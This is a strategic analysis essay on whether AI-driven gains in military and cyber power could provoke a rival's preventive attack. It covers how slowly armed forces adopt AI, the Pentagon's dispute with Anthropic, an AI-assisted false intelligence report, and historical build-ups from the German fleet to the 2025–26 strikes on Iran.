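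The same gain that would protect A once complete could provoke an attack while it is still growing, if B sees it coming. In the example, B attacks at once if it expects its odds to fall permanently below about 43% within a year, whatever A concedes in the meantime. B would have the same reason to attack whether its odds fell because A could hack B or because B could no longer hack A, so it might find even a purely defensive programme like Glasswing threatening.

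This is less dangerous because A's advantage is perishable, as Danzig describes. Suppose B expects its odds to fall for one year and then recover to an even chance as it repairs its networks, with A's new weapons still further off. If A concedes the stake for this year, waiting is worth at least 1 + 0.81 × 4 = 4.24 to B, compared with 4 for attacking now. B would wait unless it feared that A would attack first during that year. A would have some reason to attack, since its advantage would soon be gone.

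A also has trouble using secret access to deter B. If A keeps quiet, B does not know that an attack would fail and may go ahead. If A gives B proof, B can find the access and remove it. General evidence such as public test scores or the December statement does not reveal the access, but it shows only that A is good at hacking, not that it can stop this particular attack. B could easily conclude that A is beatable now but will be dangerous later. Karl Mueller's essay in the Perry World House collection raises a similar worry that even if no AI could carry out a disarming strike, a state might act to prevent one if it thought its rival was close to being able to.

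The effect on B's warning systems is probably the most dangerous. A's intelligence services would want access to B's radars, satellites and command networks, including those that control nuclear weapons, to learn what B was doing. B could not easily tell this spying from preparation for an attack, because both begin with the same kind of access. Suppose B normally puts the chance of an imminent attack at 1%, and then some of its sensors stop working. If that would happen in 90% of real attacks but only 2% of the time otherwise, B should now put the chance at about 31%. B's motive would shift from prevention to pre-emption. It would have only hours to decide whether to pre-empt an attack that might not be coming, and A's promises of concessions in later years would do little to calm it.

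## Armed forces observed: how long they take to absorb AI

Better code for old radars and new ways into B's networks strengthen A only once its armed forces use them. Someone has to buy the software, connect it to the right equipment, decide how far to trust it and teach thousands of people to fight with it. Armed forces have often been slow to do this, including some that were the first to own a new machine.

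The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, explains the differences with his adoption-capacity theory. In this theory, the spread of a new way of fighting depends on its price and the organisational change it demands. The price depends partly on whether companies also sell the technology to civilians, because commercial technology spreads faster. The organisational change is large if the innovation disrupts what a force regards as its main job, or threatens the officers who run it, such as fighter pilots in an air force. An expensive innovation that fits existing habits therefore favours the rich powers that already lead, while one that upsets those habits can let a less established force overtake them.

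Aircraft carriers are Horowitz's main example. The British navy invented them in 1918, but it had the best battleships in the world and at first wanted aircraft mainly to spot targets for their guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships, and they realized that a carrier was a moving airfield that could attack by itself. Even after everyone knew this, carriers were hard to copy because it was difficult to coordinate the ship, its aircraft and the rest of the fleet. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. When Horowitz wrote, the Chinese navy had been working on carrier operations for two decades and was only becoming competent.

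A trained AI model is cheap to copy, and companies sell it to anyone, so on price alone it should spread quickly. But some uses require an armed force to change more than others. Software that labels drone video leaves pilots and commanders with the same jobs. Replacing crewed aircraft with thousands of drones would take money and status from the people who make the decision. Horowitz gives the X-47B as an example of resistance to such changes. The American military did not fund production of this drone, which could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier without a pilot.

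### From a request to a trained unit

Suppose one of A's laboratories offers the army a program that lets old radars pick out small drones. In the United States, adopting it would normally take seven steps. The army writes a requirement, Congress provides money, officials sign a contract, security staff approve the software for military networks, testers try it on real equipment, units train with it, and commanders revise their doctrine, the shared rules for how forces fight.

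The requirement alone could take years. Until 2025 a joint process called JCIDS had to validate it, and Patt and Greenwalt, of the Hudson Institute, found that this could take more than 800 days. A wait of 800 days used up two budget cycles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*. The Joint Staff's guidance allowed 103 days, but Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that none of the documents it sampled had met that limit. Pentagon leaders began to abolish JCIDS in 2025 with the Department of Defense's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities*, and left each service to set its own requirements. They also created a board to link the most urgent problems to money, MeriTalk reports. Once the money arrives, officials may need another six months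 to sign a contract, based on CSIS figures for missiles.

The Pentagon now aims to adopt AI models much more quickly. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the administration's new name for the Defense Department, ordered its AI office to get the newest models into use within 30 days of their public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any rule not set by law. Officials who refuse a request for data have seven days to justify the refusal, and security offices are to accept one another's approvals more readily. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in the strategy that the danger of moving too slowly outweighs "the risks of imperfect alignment".

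There is some evidence that this works for software. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) reports that, by August, an official had said the department integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release.

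But installing a model does not mean that people use it well. Fortune (2026) reports that 80,000 Pentagon staff used commercial AI tools in December 2025. By the following June the number was much higher but still less than half of all employees, and nobody had shown that the work done with the tools was any good. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) says that Hegseth's strategy was the department's third for AI in about four years, so earlier orders to hurry had evidently not been enough.

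New weapons arrive much more slowly. Major American programmes now take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). GAO expects the average to rise, because several programmes have postponed important milestones without moving their delivery dates. The long waits for missiles and ships described earlier were mostly for designs that already existed. If A's models designed a wholly new weapon this June and A developed it at the average American pace, it would reach A's forces more than a decade later.

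The Pentagon has a faster acquisition route, meant to take no more than five years. Between 2018 and 2025, however, 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it did so with technology that was not ready, and some ended without anything that troops could use. The Army's augmented-reality headset, for example, was still not operational after three attempts in eight years, according to GAO's *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026). Better AI might prevent some of these failures by finding design faults sooner. But it would also need repeated testing of its own, since a separate GAO report lists the risk that a model's performance will degrade over time.

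No strategy can set a firm date for the last two steps, training and doctrine. Hegseth told each service and command to appoint an AI integration lead within 30 days, and threatened the funding of exercises that leave AI out. Those orders make experiments more likely, but they can't guarantee that officers will draw the right lesson. The British navy failed to do so with its carriers.

### Maven, Replicator and Ukraine

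The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to have software pick out objects in drone video. Horowitz considered it an easy case because it sped up analysts' work without threatening any powerful group of officers. Google supplied some of the early technology but decided not to renew its contract after employees protested in 2018.

By the 2026 war with Iran, Maven was helping to analyse intelligence and suggesting targets for air strikes. American and Israeli forces hit thousands of targets in the opening days with help from Palantir's software platforms, according to *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war* (Ma, 2026). *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (The Wall Street Journal, 2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, also used Anthropic's Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets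 and simulate battles.

The nine years between Maven's start and its use in a large war are a poor estimate of the adoption delay, because useful language models did not exist for more than half of that time. Once they did, the Pentagon could add them to the data links, screens and working habits that Maven's users had already built up. A force that has spent years on this groundwork can absorb the next model in weeks or months, but a force without it has to do most of that work first.

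A high number of targets shows how quickly better software can use up old weapons, but not how good the targeting was. The same campaign used more than 1,000 Tomahawks, which will take years to replace. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, told Schneider in *AGI and the Future of Warfare* that an army able to find every enemy soldier still lacks deterrence if it does not have the firepower to keep hitting them week after week.

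Replicator was a harder test because it involved new hardware. The Pentagon announced it in August 2023, aiming to field several thousand cheap autonomous drones and boats within two years. Horowitz, who had joined the Pentagon by then and helped drive the programme, told Schneider that it needed only about 0.05% of the defence budget. Even so, moving that money from other uses took more than 40 briefings to Congress. By the August 2025 deadline, the forces had reportedly received only hundreds of systems. Horowitz has an interest in blaming the budget rules, but they do explain why moving a small sum could take up so much of senior officials' time.

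Ukraine has moved much faster. Ukrainian drone operators told Joshi that an average pilot hits the target with perhaps 15 to 20% of attack drones and an elite pilot with up to 75%. Jamming often cuts the radio link just before impact. If AI guides the drone over the last few hundred metres, it no longer needs the link, the hit rate is above 80%, and an operator needs only about 30 minutes of training. These figures come from people who fly or build the drones, not from a controlled trial. If they are roughly right, 100 drones flown by average pilots would score about 80 hits instead of 15 to 20. Without AI guidance, those pilots would need at least four times as many drones to score that many hits.

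Joshi gives several reasons why Western countries would struggle to match this pace. Ukraine has set aside many peacetime rules, such as those on where to put an explosives plant. It uses Chinese parts that American law bars from US military drones, and accepts products that Western auditors would reject. It also put a strong civilian software industry to work on the war. Even so, AI guidance became common only after about three years of full-scale war, and it was added to a simple weapon that soldiers already used in huge numbers. The British air force does not expect an autonomous fighter aircraft to be viable before 2040. Horowitz suspects that air forces underestimate how quickly AI will improve, but that they may be right about how long a new aircraft takes to design and build.

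### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government that depends on private laboratories may also have to bargain with them to use its own country's leading software. Hegseth's January strategy required officials to write "any lawful use" into every AI contract within 180 days. Anthropic wanted limits on how the armed forces used Claude. By the time its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Hegseth in February, the company had reduced these to two: no surveillance of Americans and no fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth replied that the maker of a missile does not get to choose its targets. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and barred its products from military use.

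The government's break with Anthropic was messy. Within hours of President Trump's announcement that the government would stop using Claude, American forces used it in an attack on Iran. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, recalled his alarm that a supplier's software might go down or refuse a request in the middle of a war. Two months later Anthropic announced Mythos, the strongest hacking model yet, and the National Security Agency received permission to keep using it experimentally. In mid-July the Air Force told its contractors to remove all Anthropic products by 1 September, but within a month it said they could ignore the order for the time being.

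The courts have not ended the dispute. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation of Anthropic under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Air Force had warned its contractors in August that its instructions could change again depending on the litigation.

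Pentagon officials said that by August nearly all the military systems that had used Claude were running other companies' models, and Maven no longer used it at all. If so, the armed forces took about half a year to replace a deeply embedded supplier, which is slow for software but very fast compared with fielding a new weapon. They could do so because several American companies had models of similar quality. If a single laboratory held A's lead, a dispute like this could deprive A of most of that lead until the dispute ended.

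### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report written partly with AI. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed this for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to put the answer into a standard report format, which made it look like checked intelligence.

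Military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the underlying evidence and called off the operation. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, presents the incident as a far more concrete danger than rogue AI. His title goes further than the evidence, because the account rests on four anonymous sources, only one of whom said the report "almost started a war", and China might have answered a boarding with a protest rather than force. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

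The mistake is still a good example of adoption that skipped steps. The analyst had the tool, but the armed forces had no single standard for checking its output. Testing and doctrine are slow partly because organisations use them to find such errors before they do harm. If A drops them to shorten its conversion lag, it also raises the chance of a clash with B that neither government intended, at a time when B already fears the future.

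### The Chinese armed forces

Horowitz worries that American companies will make the breakthroughs while the American government is slow to use them, and that China will "get there later, but adopt the upside faster". Suppose A gains a capability seven months before B, the average Chinese lag according to Epoch AI, but A's forces need three years to absorb it and B's need two. B would then field it five months before A, and would have little reason to attack over A's software lead.

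It is hard to tell whether China's forces are quicker, because China has no public equivalent of GAO's audits. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language articles by defence experts, who worried about poor military data, vulnerable networks, weak testing and commanders' trust in AI, problems that American officials would recognise. China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so it lacks the combat data that Hegseth's strategy counts as an American advantage. Since 2023 a corruption purge has also removed two former defence ministers and senior commanders of the missile force. Officers who fear investigation may be reluctant to take risks with an unproven system, although they may also be quick to obey an order from the top.

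China's private companies seem less hesitant. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that one firm claimed to have used public ship and flight data to locate more than 100 American warships in a few days in early 2026. American officials doubted that such firms could penetrate stealth communications but found their rise worrying. A company's sales pitch is weak evidence about an army, but it does suggest that China's armed forces, like America's, could buy some capabilities they are slow to develop themselves.

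### Which delays a frightened government could remove

All these records come from states that were at peace, fighting a weaker opponent, or, in Ukraine's case, short of money and industry. A rich state that feared for its survival might move faster than any of them. AI could also speed up adoption by writing the code that connects old systems, preparing security paperwork, tutoring recruits and running thousands of simulated battles. A general-purpose model that follows plain instructions is easier to use than earlier military software, so it should spread faster according to Horowitz's theory. In the extreme case, A would build new AI-controlled robot units and leave the old organisation as it was.

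| Part of the delay | Mostly a choice? | What would remain in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a requirement | Yes | Days, if one person can decide |
| Moving money | Yes | A vote in the legislature, or less if emergency funds exist |
| Approving software for networks | Largely | A search for flaws that an enemy could exploit |
| Disputes with suppliers | Largely | Time to switch, if another company has an equally good model |
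| Connecting old equipment | In part | Separate work on each type of radar, aircraft or missile |
| Testing | In part | Trials on real equipment, against an enemy that adapts |
| Training | In part | Under an hour for a simple drone, far longer for a fleet |
| New doctrine | Hardly | Exercises or combat, and officers willing to change their minds |

Trust is hard to place in such a table. A government can decide to rely on an untested system, but that will not make the system reliable. Simulation can provide much experience cheaply, but its designers have to guess how B would respond, and B will try to do something they have not thought of.

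At a reasonable guess, a frightened leader with good groundwork could absorb software for intelligence and planning within weeks or months, and cheap drones within a year or two. Crews can begin training while the factories are still working, so much of this time would overlap with production. Complex weapons and whole new ways of fighting would probably take several years even in an emergency, unless robot units can do without the old organisation.

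### What slow adoption does to the rival's choice

Slow adoption by A's forces postpones the danger B fears. In the bargaining example where B's odds hold steady and then collapse, B takes A's concessions each year and attacks in the last year before the collapse. If A's new weapons take three years to build and its forces need two more to learn to use them, B attacks in the fifth year rather than the third. B can use the extra time to copy A's AI models or negotiate. Evan Medeiros, a former White House official, told The New York Times that Chinese officials see a "gap in capability" and seem more willing to discuss AI than nuclear arms.

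Slow adoption also weakens the belief that would justify a strike. Horowitz argues that China would attack over AGI only if it thought that AGI was a finish line, that coming second was worthless, and that it could see exactly what to hit and when. Coming second is worth a good deal if the winner's armed forces need years to use the AI its laboratories have built. When armed forces adopt AI unit by unit, B's odds also fall gradually, which leaves the most room for a peaceful deal.

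But the same delay keeps A weak for longer. Software improvements can discourage an attack by lowering B's odds of winning, though only once A's forces are using them, and security reviews or lawsuits can delay that.

B also cannot count on the delay to last, because so much of it is the leader's choice. An emergency order could clear a backlog of several years in a few months, and B might learn of it too late. Fear of missing its last opportunity could lead B to attack early. A leader whose laboratories are far ahead of its armed forces could look safe to B for years and then, after one change of policy, seem about to gain a large military advantage.

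## The historical record: attack and restraint during a rival's build-up

Several governments have faced B's choice of whether to attack early, while a rival was gathering ships, bombs or aircraft that it could not yet use well. Six cases between 1898 and 2026 allow a rough comparison. In some of them, the state that feared the shift in power was still the stronger of the two, so its position was more comfortable than B's.

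### The German fleet before 1914

In June 1897 Rear Admiral Alfred Tirpitz, who was about to take over Germany's naval office, proposed a fleet of battleships directed at Britain. The German parliament passed navy laws in 1898 and 1900 that made public how many battleships Germany planned to have. An internal memo of February 1900, reprinted in German History in Documents and Images' *The “Risk Fleet”*, put the German battle fleet of 1920 at a third of British strength under the first law and two-thirds under the second. For many of the years before then, Germany would have enough ships to alarm Britain but too few to survive a British attack. Tirpitz called this period the "danger zone", an older term for a window of vulnerability.

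The crews were even less ready than the ships. Seligmann explains in *The Anglo-German Naval Race, 1898–1914* that most German sailors were conscripts who served for three years and left the navy at about the time they became useful. New recruits replaced them each October, and German commanders complained that the fleet was ready for war only four months a year.

In late 1904 Sir John Fisher, the professional head of the Royal Navy, suggested to King Edward VII that Britain seize the German fleet at its base in Kiel. The king reportedly told him he must be mad. Fisher may only have wanted the Germans to hear of the idea, since he repeated it to a journalist he hardly knew and the navy seems never to have studied it. German leaders took such talk seriously. Germans remembered that Britain had attacked neutral Copenhagen in 1807 to take the Danish fleet, and the Kaiser began quiet preparations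 for a British attack in the spring.

Britain never attacked, because it had easier ways to stay ahead. It built more ships, brought squadrons home from distant seas, raised taxes and settled its quarrels with France and Russia. In *The Making of a Naval Race*, published by 1914-1918-online, Dirk Bönker counts 45 modern British battleships and battle cruisers in service or under construction when war began, against 26 German ones. He thinks Britain had won the race almost as soon as it started.

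The biggest late scare came in 1912, when Germany planned to add 15,000 officers and men to its navy. Winston Churchill, then the minister for the Royal Navy, reckoned that this would keep about four-fifths of the German fleet permanently ready for war. *The battlefleet and the growing risk of war with Britain (1911–1912)* (Röhl, 2014) describes the Kaiser and Tirpitz pressing for faster building despite the danger of a preventive strike, even though Tirpitz admitted that his fleet would hardly stand a chance. Germany spent more than a decade in the danger zone without being attacked. The naval race soured relations, but 1914-1918-online does not treat it as the cause of the decision for war in 1914. The stronger preventive motive that summer was Germany's own fear of Russia, whose growing land power it had little hope of matching.

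### The American atomic monopoly, 1945–1949

After Hiroshima everyone knew that the United States could build atomic bombs, but almost nobody knew how many it had. In a 1949 speech, Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put the weapons under civilian control, asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred (Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010).

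For the first few years the answer was close to his lowest figure. In 1946 the United States had fewer than a dozen of the uranium and plutonium cores that a bomb needs, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002), while an estimated 400 were needed to defeat the Soviet Union. It also had no teams to assemble the few bombs it could make. Someone in the room when President Truman learned this in 1947 remembered that he "looked grim and gray". Around that time the stockpile probably held parts for seven bombs, none fully assembled.

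The US government did not release yearly totals for its early nuclear stockpile until 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*. The stockpile held 13 weapons in mid-1947, about 50 in 1948 and about 170 in 1949, and it did not pass 400 until 1951. The United States therefore took about six years after first using the bomb to build as many as its planners thought they needed.

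The bombs were also hard to deliver. The standard bomb was too big and heavy, had a badly shaped tail and took a long time to assemble. Military Wiki counts 65 B-29 bombers altered to carry atomic weapons by the end of 1947, including those built during the war. These aircraft could not fly from the United States to Soviet cities and back, so they depended on bases abroad. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, Truman sent B-29s to Britain as a warning, but none of them could carry an atomic bomb.

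Better bomb designs shortened part of the wait. New cores combined scarce plutonium with more plentiful uranium, and after a series of tests in the spring of 1948 the United States could double its stockpile. The new designs got more bombs out of material the country already had, much as a better algorithm gets more out of existing chips. But the armed forces wanted still more, and meeting their 1949 request required another uranium plant and changes to a reactor still under construction.

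Americans disagreed about how long their atomic lead would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, spoke of up to 20 years, while many of its scientists expected three to five. In July 1949, a month before the first Soviet test, American intelligence still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

The Soviet Union, the lagging rival, never attacked to end the American monopoly on atomic bombs. It rushed its own bomb project, helped by spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who passed on information about both the design and production of American bombs. It also kept a large army in central Europe that American planners did not expect to be able to stop. In 1946 Stalin told a British journalist that atomic bombs could frighten people with weak nerves but could not decide a war because there were not enough of them, a claim that was partly bravado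 but correct at the time.

An attack would have made little sense for Stalin. His country had lost around 27 million people in the war with Germany, and the case also fails two of the five conditions for a preventive attack. His bombers could not destroy reactors and uranium plants on the other side of an ocean, so an attack would not have set the United States back, and he had good reason to think that he could catch up in peace within a few years. A state that could reach A's data centres with missiles or hackers would face a harder choice than Stalin.

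The United States did not use its lead to disarm the Soviet Union either. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Rodriguez in 2025 that American leaders did not think the public would tolerate such an attack and did not want another war. The small American stockpile was another reason, at least until 1949. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, some influential Americans called for preventive strikes even in the 1950s, when the Soviet Union had its own bombs.

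### Egypt's new weapons and Israel's attack in 1956

On 27 September 1955 the Egyptian leader Gamal Abdel Nasser announced that he was buying arms from Czechoslovakia, which was acting for the Soviet Union. The purchase is usually put at about 230 tanks, 100 self-propelled guns and 200 aircraft, including jet fighters and bombers. Israel had only a few dozen jets, and until then the Western powers had kept arms sales to the region low. The purchase was likely to change the military balance within about a year.

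The deal was public, and Israel could follow the deliveries. But Egypt had bought weapons faster than it could train people to use them. Its pilots had flown British aircraft, its mechanics had to learn Soviet engines, and its officers had never commanded so much armour. Israeli estimates of how long Egypt would need ranged from several months to a year or two.

Moshe Dayan, the Israeli chief of staff, wanted to fight before the Egyptians were ready. In the autumn of 1955 David Ben-Gurion, returning as prime minister, told him to prepare an attack on the Straits of Tiran, where Egypt was blocking ships bound for Israel's southern port. The cabinet refused to approve it that winter. Ministers feared the world would treat Israel as the aggressor, and some still hoped the United States would sell them weapons. British troops also remained in the Suez Canal zone until June 1956, and Israel had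 no good defence for its cities against Egypt's new bombers.

Two changes over the next year made an attack much easier. France secretly agreed in June 1956 to supply Israel with modern jets and tanks. The following month Nasser nationalised the Suez Canal, which gave Britain and France their own reasons to fight him. The three governments agreed on a joint plan in October, and Israel attacked on the 29th, 13 months after Nasser announced his arms deal with Czechoslovakia.

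Egypt still had far more new aircraft than crews. By most accounts, only about 30 of its MiG fighters and about a dozen of its new bombers were in working squadrons. French squadrons based in Israel helped guard its cities, and from 31 October British and French aircraft destroyed much of the Egyptian air force on the ground. Israel took almost all of the Sinai peninsula in about a week.

The case is the closest of the six to B's attack in June, because Israel struck an opponent whose purchases had not yet become fielded military power. But Israel let Egypt train for a full year before attacking, although that gap was widest at the start. Israel's own chances probably improved during the year, because its pilots already flew French jets and could learn the new ones quickly. Allies can improve a threatened state's odds faster than its rival's training reduces them, so B might also wait for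 a better moment if an ally could sell it good chips.

Historians also disagree about how much the arms purchase mattered. Israel wanted to end the blockade and stop raids across its border, and it might not have been offered two great powers as partners again. The window helped persuade Dayan and Ben-Gurion, but it had not been enough to persuade the cabinet in 1955.

The attack weakened Egypt only briefly. Israel withdrew by March 1957 under American and Soviet pressure, and the Soviet Union soon replaced the weapons Egypt had lost. Israel did gain a decade of open shipping and a fairly quiet border, with United Nations troops in Sinai. When Nasser sent those troops away in 1967 and closed the straits again, Israel attacked a second time.

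### China's nuclear programme in 1963–64 and 1969

American spy planes and satellites had found China's main nuclear sites by the early 1960s. President Kennedy was deeply worried, Fuhrmann writes, and his officials considered strikes with small nuclear weapons as well as sabotage by agents from Taiwan. In July 1963 Kennedy had an envoy sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who showed no interest in joint action. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided they would rather accept a Chinese test than launch an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb the next month.

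Officials thought the military consequences of an attack would be too serious, and doubted that it would do more than delay China's nuclear program. The lag between a test explosion and a weapon that could strike the United States also made it safer to wait. China's first missile able to reach the American mainland entered service only in 1981, and the United States used the many years before then to strengthen its own forces and improve relations with China.

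After Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March 1969, the Soviet Union seriously considered striking China's nuclear facilities. That August, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to such a strike. By then China had a small number of nuclear weapons but no missile that could reach Moscow, so its arsenal was visible but still far from secure.

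Moscow did not attack, and the two governments opened talks in October. The threat may have been meant mainly to force China to negotiate. If the plan was real, Soviet leaders had several reasons to drop it, including American disapproval, the size of the Chinese army and the chance that one or two bombs would survive a strike. Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist who thought nuclear weapons made states more careful, wrote that preventive strikes on states that might have such weapons "are hard to imagine". Fuhrmann cites the 1969 crisis against him because Soviet leaders evidently could imagine one, although they held back, as Waltz expected.

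### Israel's strike on Iraq's reactor in 1981

France supplied Iraq with Osiraq, a research reactor near Baghdad that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected. Israel believed that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. In June 1981 the reactor did not yet contain its fuel, but Israeli leaders expected it to be running within months. Bombing it after that might have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Israel therefore had a fairly clear date after which an attack would be much harder to justify, which governments in these situations rarely have.

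Iran, at war with Iraq, bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in September 1980 but did only minor damage. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 7 June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built three, four or five nuclear bombs.

Whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb is still in dispute. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor, so it lost its most obvious way to make plutonium. But inspectors and French technicians would have made it hard to divert material from Osiraq in secret. After the raid, Iraq put far more people and money into enriching uranium at undeclared sites. The United States bombed Iraq's nuclear facilities in 1991 but missed some because it did not know where they were or that they existed. The programme ended only after Iraq lost that war and had to let in inspectors with much stronger powers.

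Israel's 2007 raid on a Syrian reactor had a more lasting effect than its raid on Iraq's, as far as anyone knows. Both targets were single facilities on which the rest of the programme depended, which Fuhrmann considers important to a raid's chances of success. The outcomes differed because Iraq started again in hiding. It had the money and the scientists to do so, and its leader seems to have wanted a bomb more after the raid than before. A state that lost a data centre to B could likewise spread its computers over many secret sites.

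### The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026

By June 2025 Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the level used in bombs. IAEA inspectors had measured it, so the build-up was unusually visible. Iran did not have a weapon, and American intelligence agencies said its leaders had not decided to build one. Israel said the danger was immediate, while American analysts, looking at much the same evidence, reportedly thought Iran could be as much as three years from a bomb it could deliver.

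Israel attacked on 13 June, and the United States joined on 22 June with strikes on three nuclear sites, one of them deep inside a mountain. The timing depended on the attackers' position as well as on Iran's progress. As in 1956, the threatened state attacked when its odds had improved. In the previous year Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and had damaged Iran's air defences.

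Early estimates of how far the attack had set back the programme ranged from a few months to about two years. In response, Iran stopped cooperating with the inspectors, who could no longer say where the enriched uranium was.

Less than a year later, American and Israeli forces attacked again, in the air campaign that depleted American missile stocks. Fuhrmann had warned before either attack that Iran's many sites made it a harder target than Iraq or Syria. The two campaigns support him, since the first did not remove the need for the second. A state that attacks to buy time may have to keep attacking, and each round uses up weapons it might need against another opponent.

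### What separated attack from restraint

| Case | Could the threatened state keep up in peace? | How far could an attack undo the build-up? | How hard could the target hit back? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German fleet | Yes, by building more ships | For years | Hard, chiefly on land against France | No attack |
| American monopoly | Yes, within a few years | Hardly at all | Very hard | No attack |
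| Egypt, 1955–56 | In part, with French arms | For a year or two | Weakly, once Britain and France joined in | Attack after 13 months |
| China, 1963–64 | Yes, the United States was far ahead | For a few years at best | On land in Asia | No attack |
| China, 1969 | Yes, the Soviet Union was far ahead | In part | With a huge army and a few nuclear weapons | No attack |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel would not risk it | One route to the bomb | Weakly | Attack |
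| Iran, 2025 | Israel would not risk it | Months to about two years | With missiles, but no nuclear weapons | Attack, repeated in 2026 |

The states that held back all faced a great power, or a country as large as China, and expected to stay ahead or catch up without a war. The states that were attacked were regional powers without nuclear weapons. Either the target's strength or the hope of keeping up without a war could explain this pattern, and seven episodes are too few to separate the two explanations. They could lead to opposite predictions about AI, because the United States is a very strong target, but a Chinese government might one day conclude that it could not catch up.

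Larger sets of cases provide a little more evidence. Fuhrmann, writing before the strikes on Iran, counted more than a dozen attacks by states since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Most took place during wars already under way. Egypt, India, Pakistan and the Soviet Union seriously considered other strikes but did not carry them out. India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved an attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s, then called it off at the last minute.

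Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They compared these statistically with the far more common cases in which nobody planned an attack. Three things made an attack or a plan more likely: the two states had already fought a violent conflict, the state with the nuclear programme was highly authoritarian, or the two states' foreign policies differed widely.

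The effect of earlier conflict is statistically clear but imprecise, with a coefficient of 2.85, a standard error of 1.01 and a plausible range from about 0.9 to 4.8. In 2020, Fox and colleagues re-ran Fuhrmann and Kreps's analysis with the original data and code and got the same numbers. This rules out a calculation error but cannot show whether the historians' records of who considered attacking are complete.

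In the 2009 version of their paper, Fuhrmann and Kreps found no sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation held attackers back. Yet Fuhrmann's case histories describe the United States sparing Chinese and North Korean sites partly for fear of the military consequences, and India worrying that the world would condemn it. The discrepancy may arise partly because the data cover plans as well as attacks. Kennedy is counted as a leader who considered striking, and the analysis may better explain why he considered it than why he didn't do it.

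Sobek, Foster and Robison address B's question of timing more directly. They compared states at different stages of a nuclear weapons programme and found that the risk of being attacked rises as a state gets closer to the bomb, especially in disputes over territory. Once the state has the bomb, the risk falls sharply, though not below that of states that never sought one. This pattern resembles the bargaining example in which B takes A's concessions and attacks shortly before the new weapons arrive. But the study covers armed conflict of any kind, so some of these states may have been attacked for reasons unrelated to their programmes. Some may also have sought the bomb because they expected a war.

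In *Windows of opportunity*, Lebow argued that leaders often let favourable moments for attack pass, and that political needs explain their choice of war better than the military balance does. In 1905, for example, Germany settled for a diplomatic quarrel over Morocco, even though Japan had just beaten Russia and France would have had to fight almost alone. Germany went to war nine years later, when Russia had largely recovered.

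Van Evera gives shifts in power more weight, and tests the idea on Japan, on Germany, and on the United States between 1950 and 1954. In MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on the same theory, the risk of war is greater the more relative power fluctuates. Both men can be right, because a window may double the chance of a war that was unlikely to begin with. Most windows in the historical record would then still have closed without war, but the added risk would be a serious danger for A's government.

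### How well the comparison fits AI

States have fought preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage, as Rendall and colleagues say. But the famous cases give a distorted picture, because people remember the build-ups that ended in war and few study the rivalries that faded away. Stevenson, introducing the volume that contains Seligmann's chapter, describes several of these. Britain and France competed over warships for two decades in the mid-nineteenth century without going to war with each other. Argentina and Chile did the same until 1902, when they ran short of money and Britain helped them agree to stop ordering large warships. In East Asia, however, Japan built up its forces after 1895 and attacked Russia in 1904. Nobody has a full list of such rivalries, so we can't tell what share of them led to an attack.

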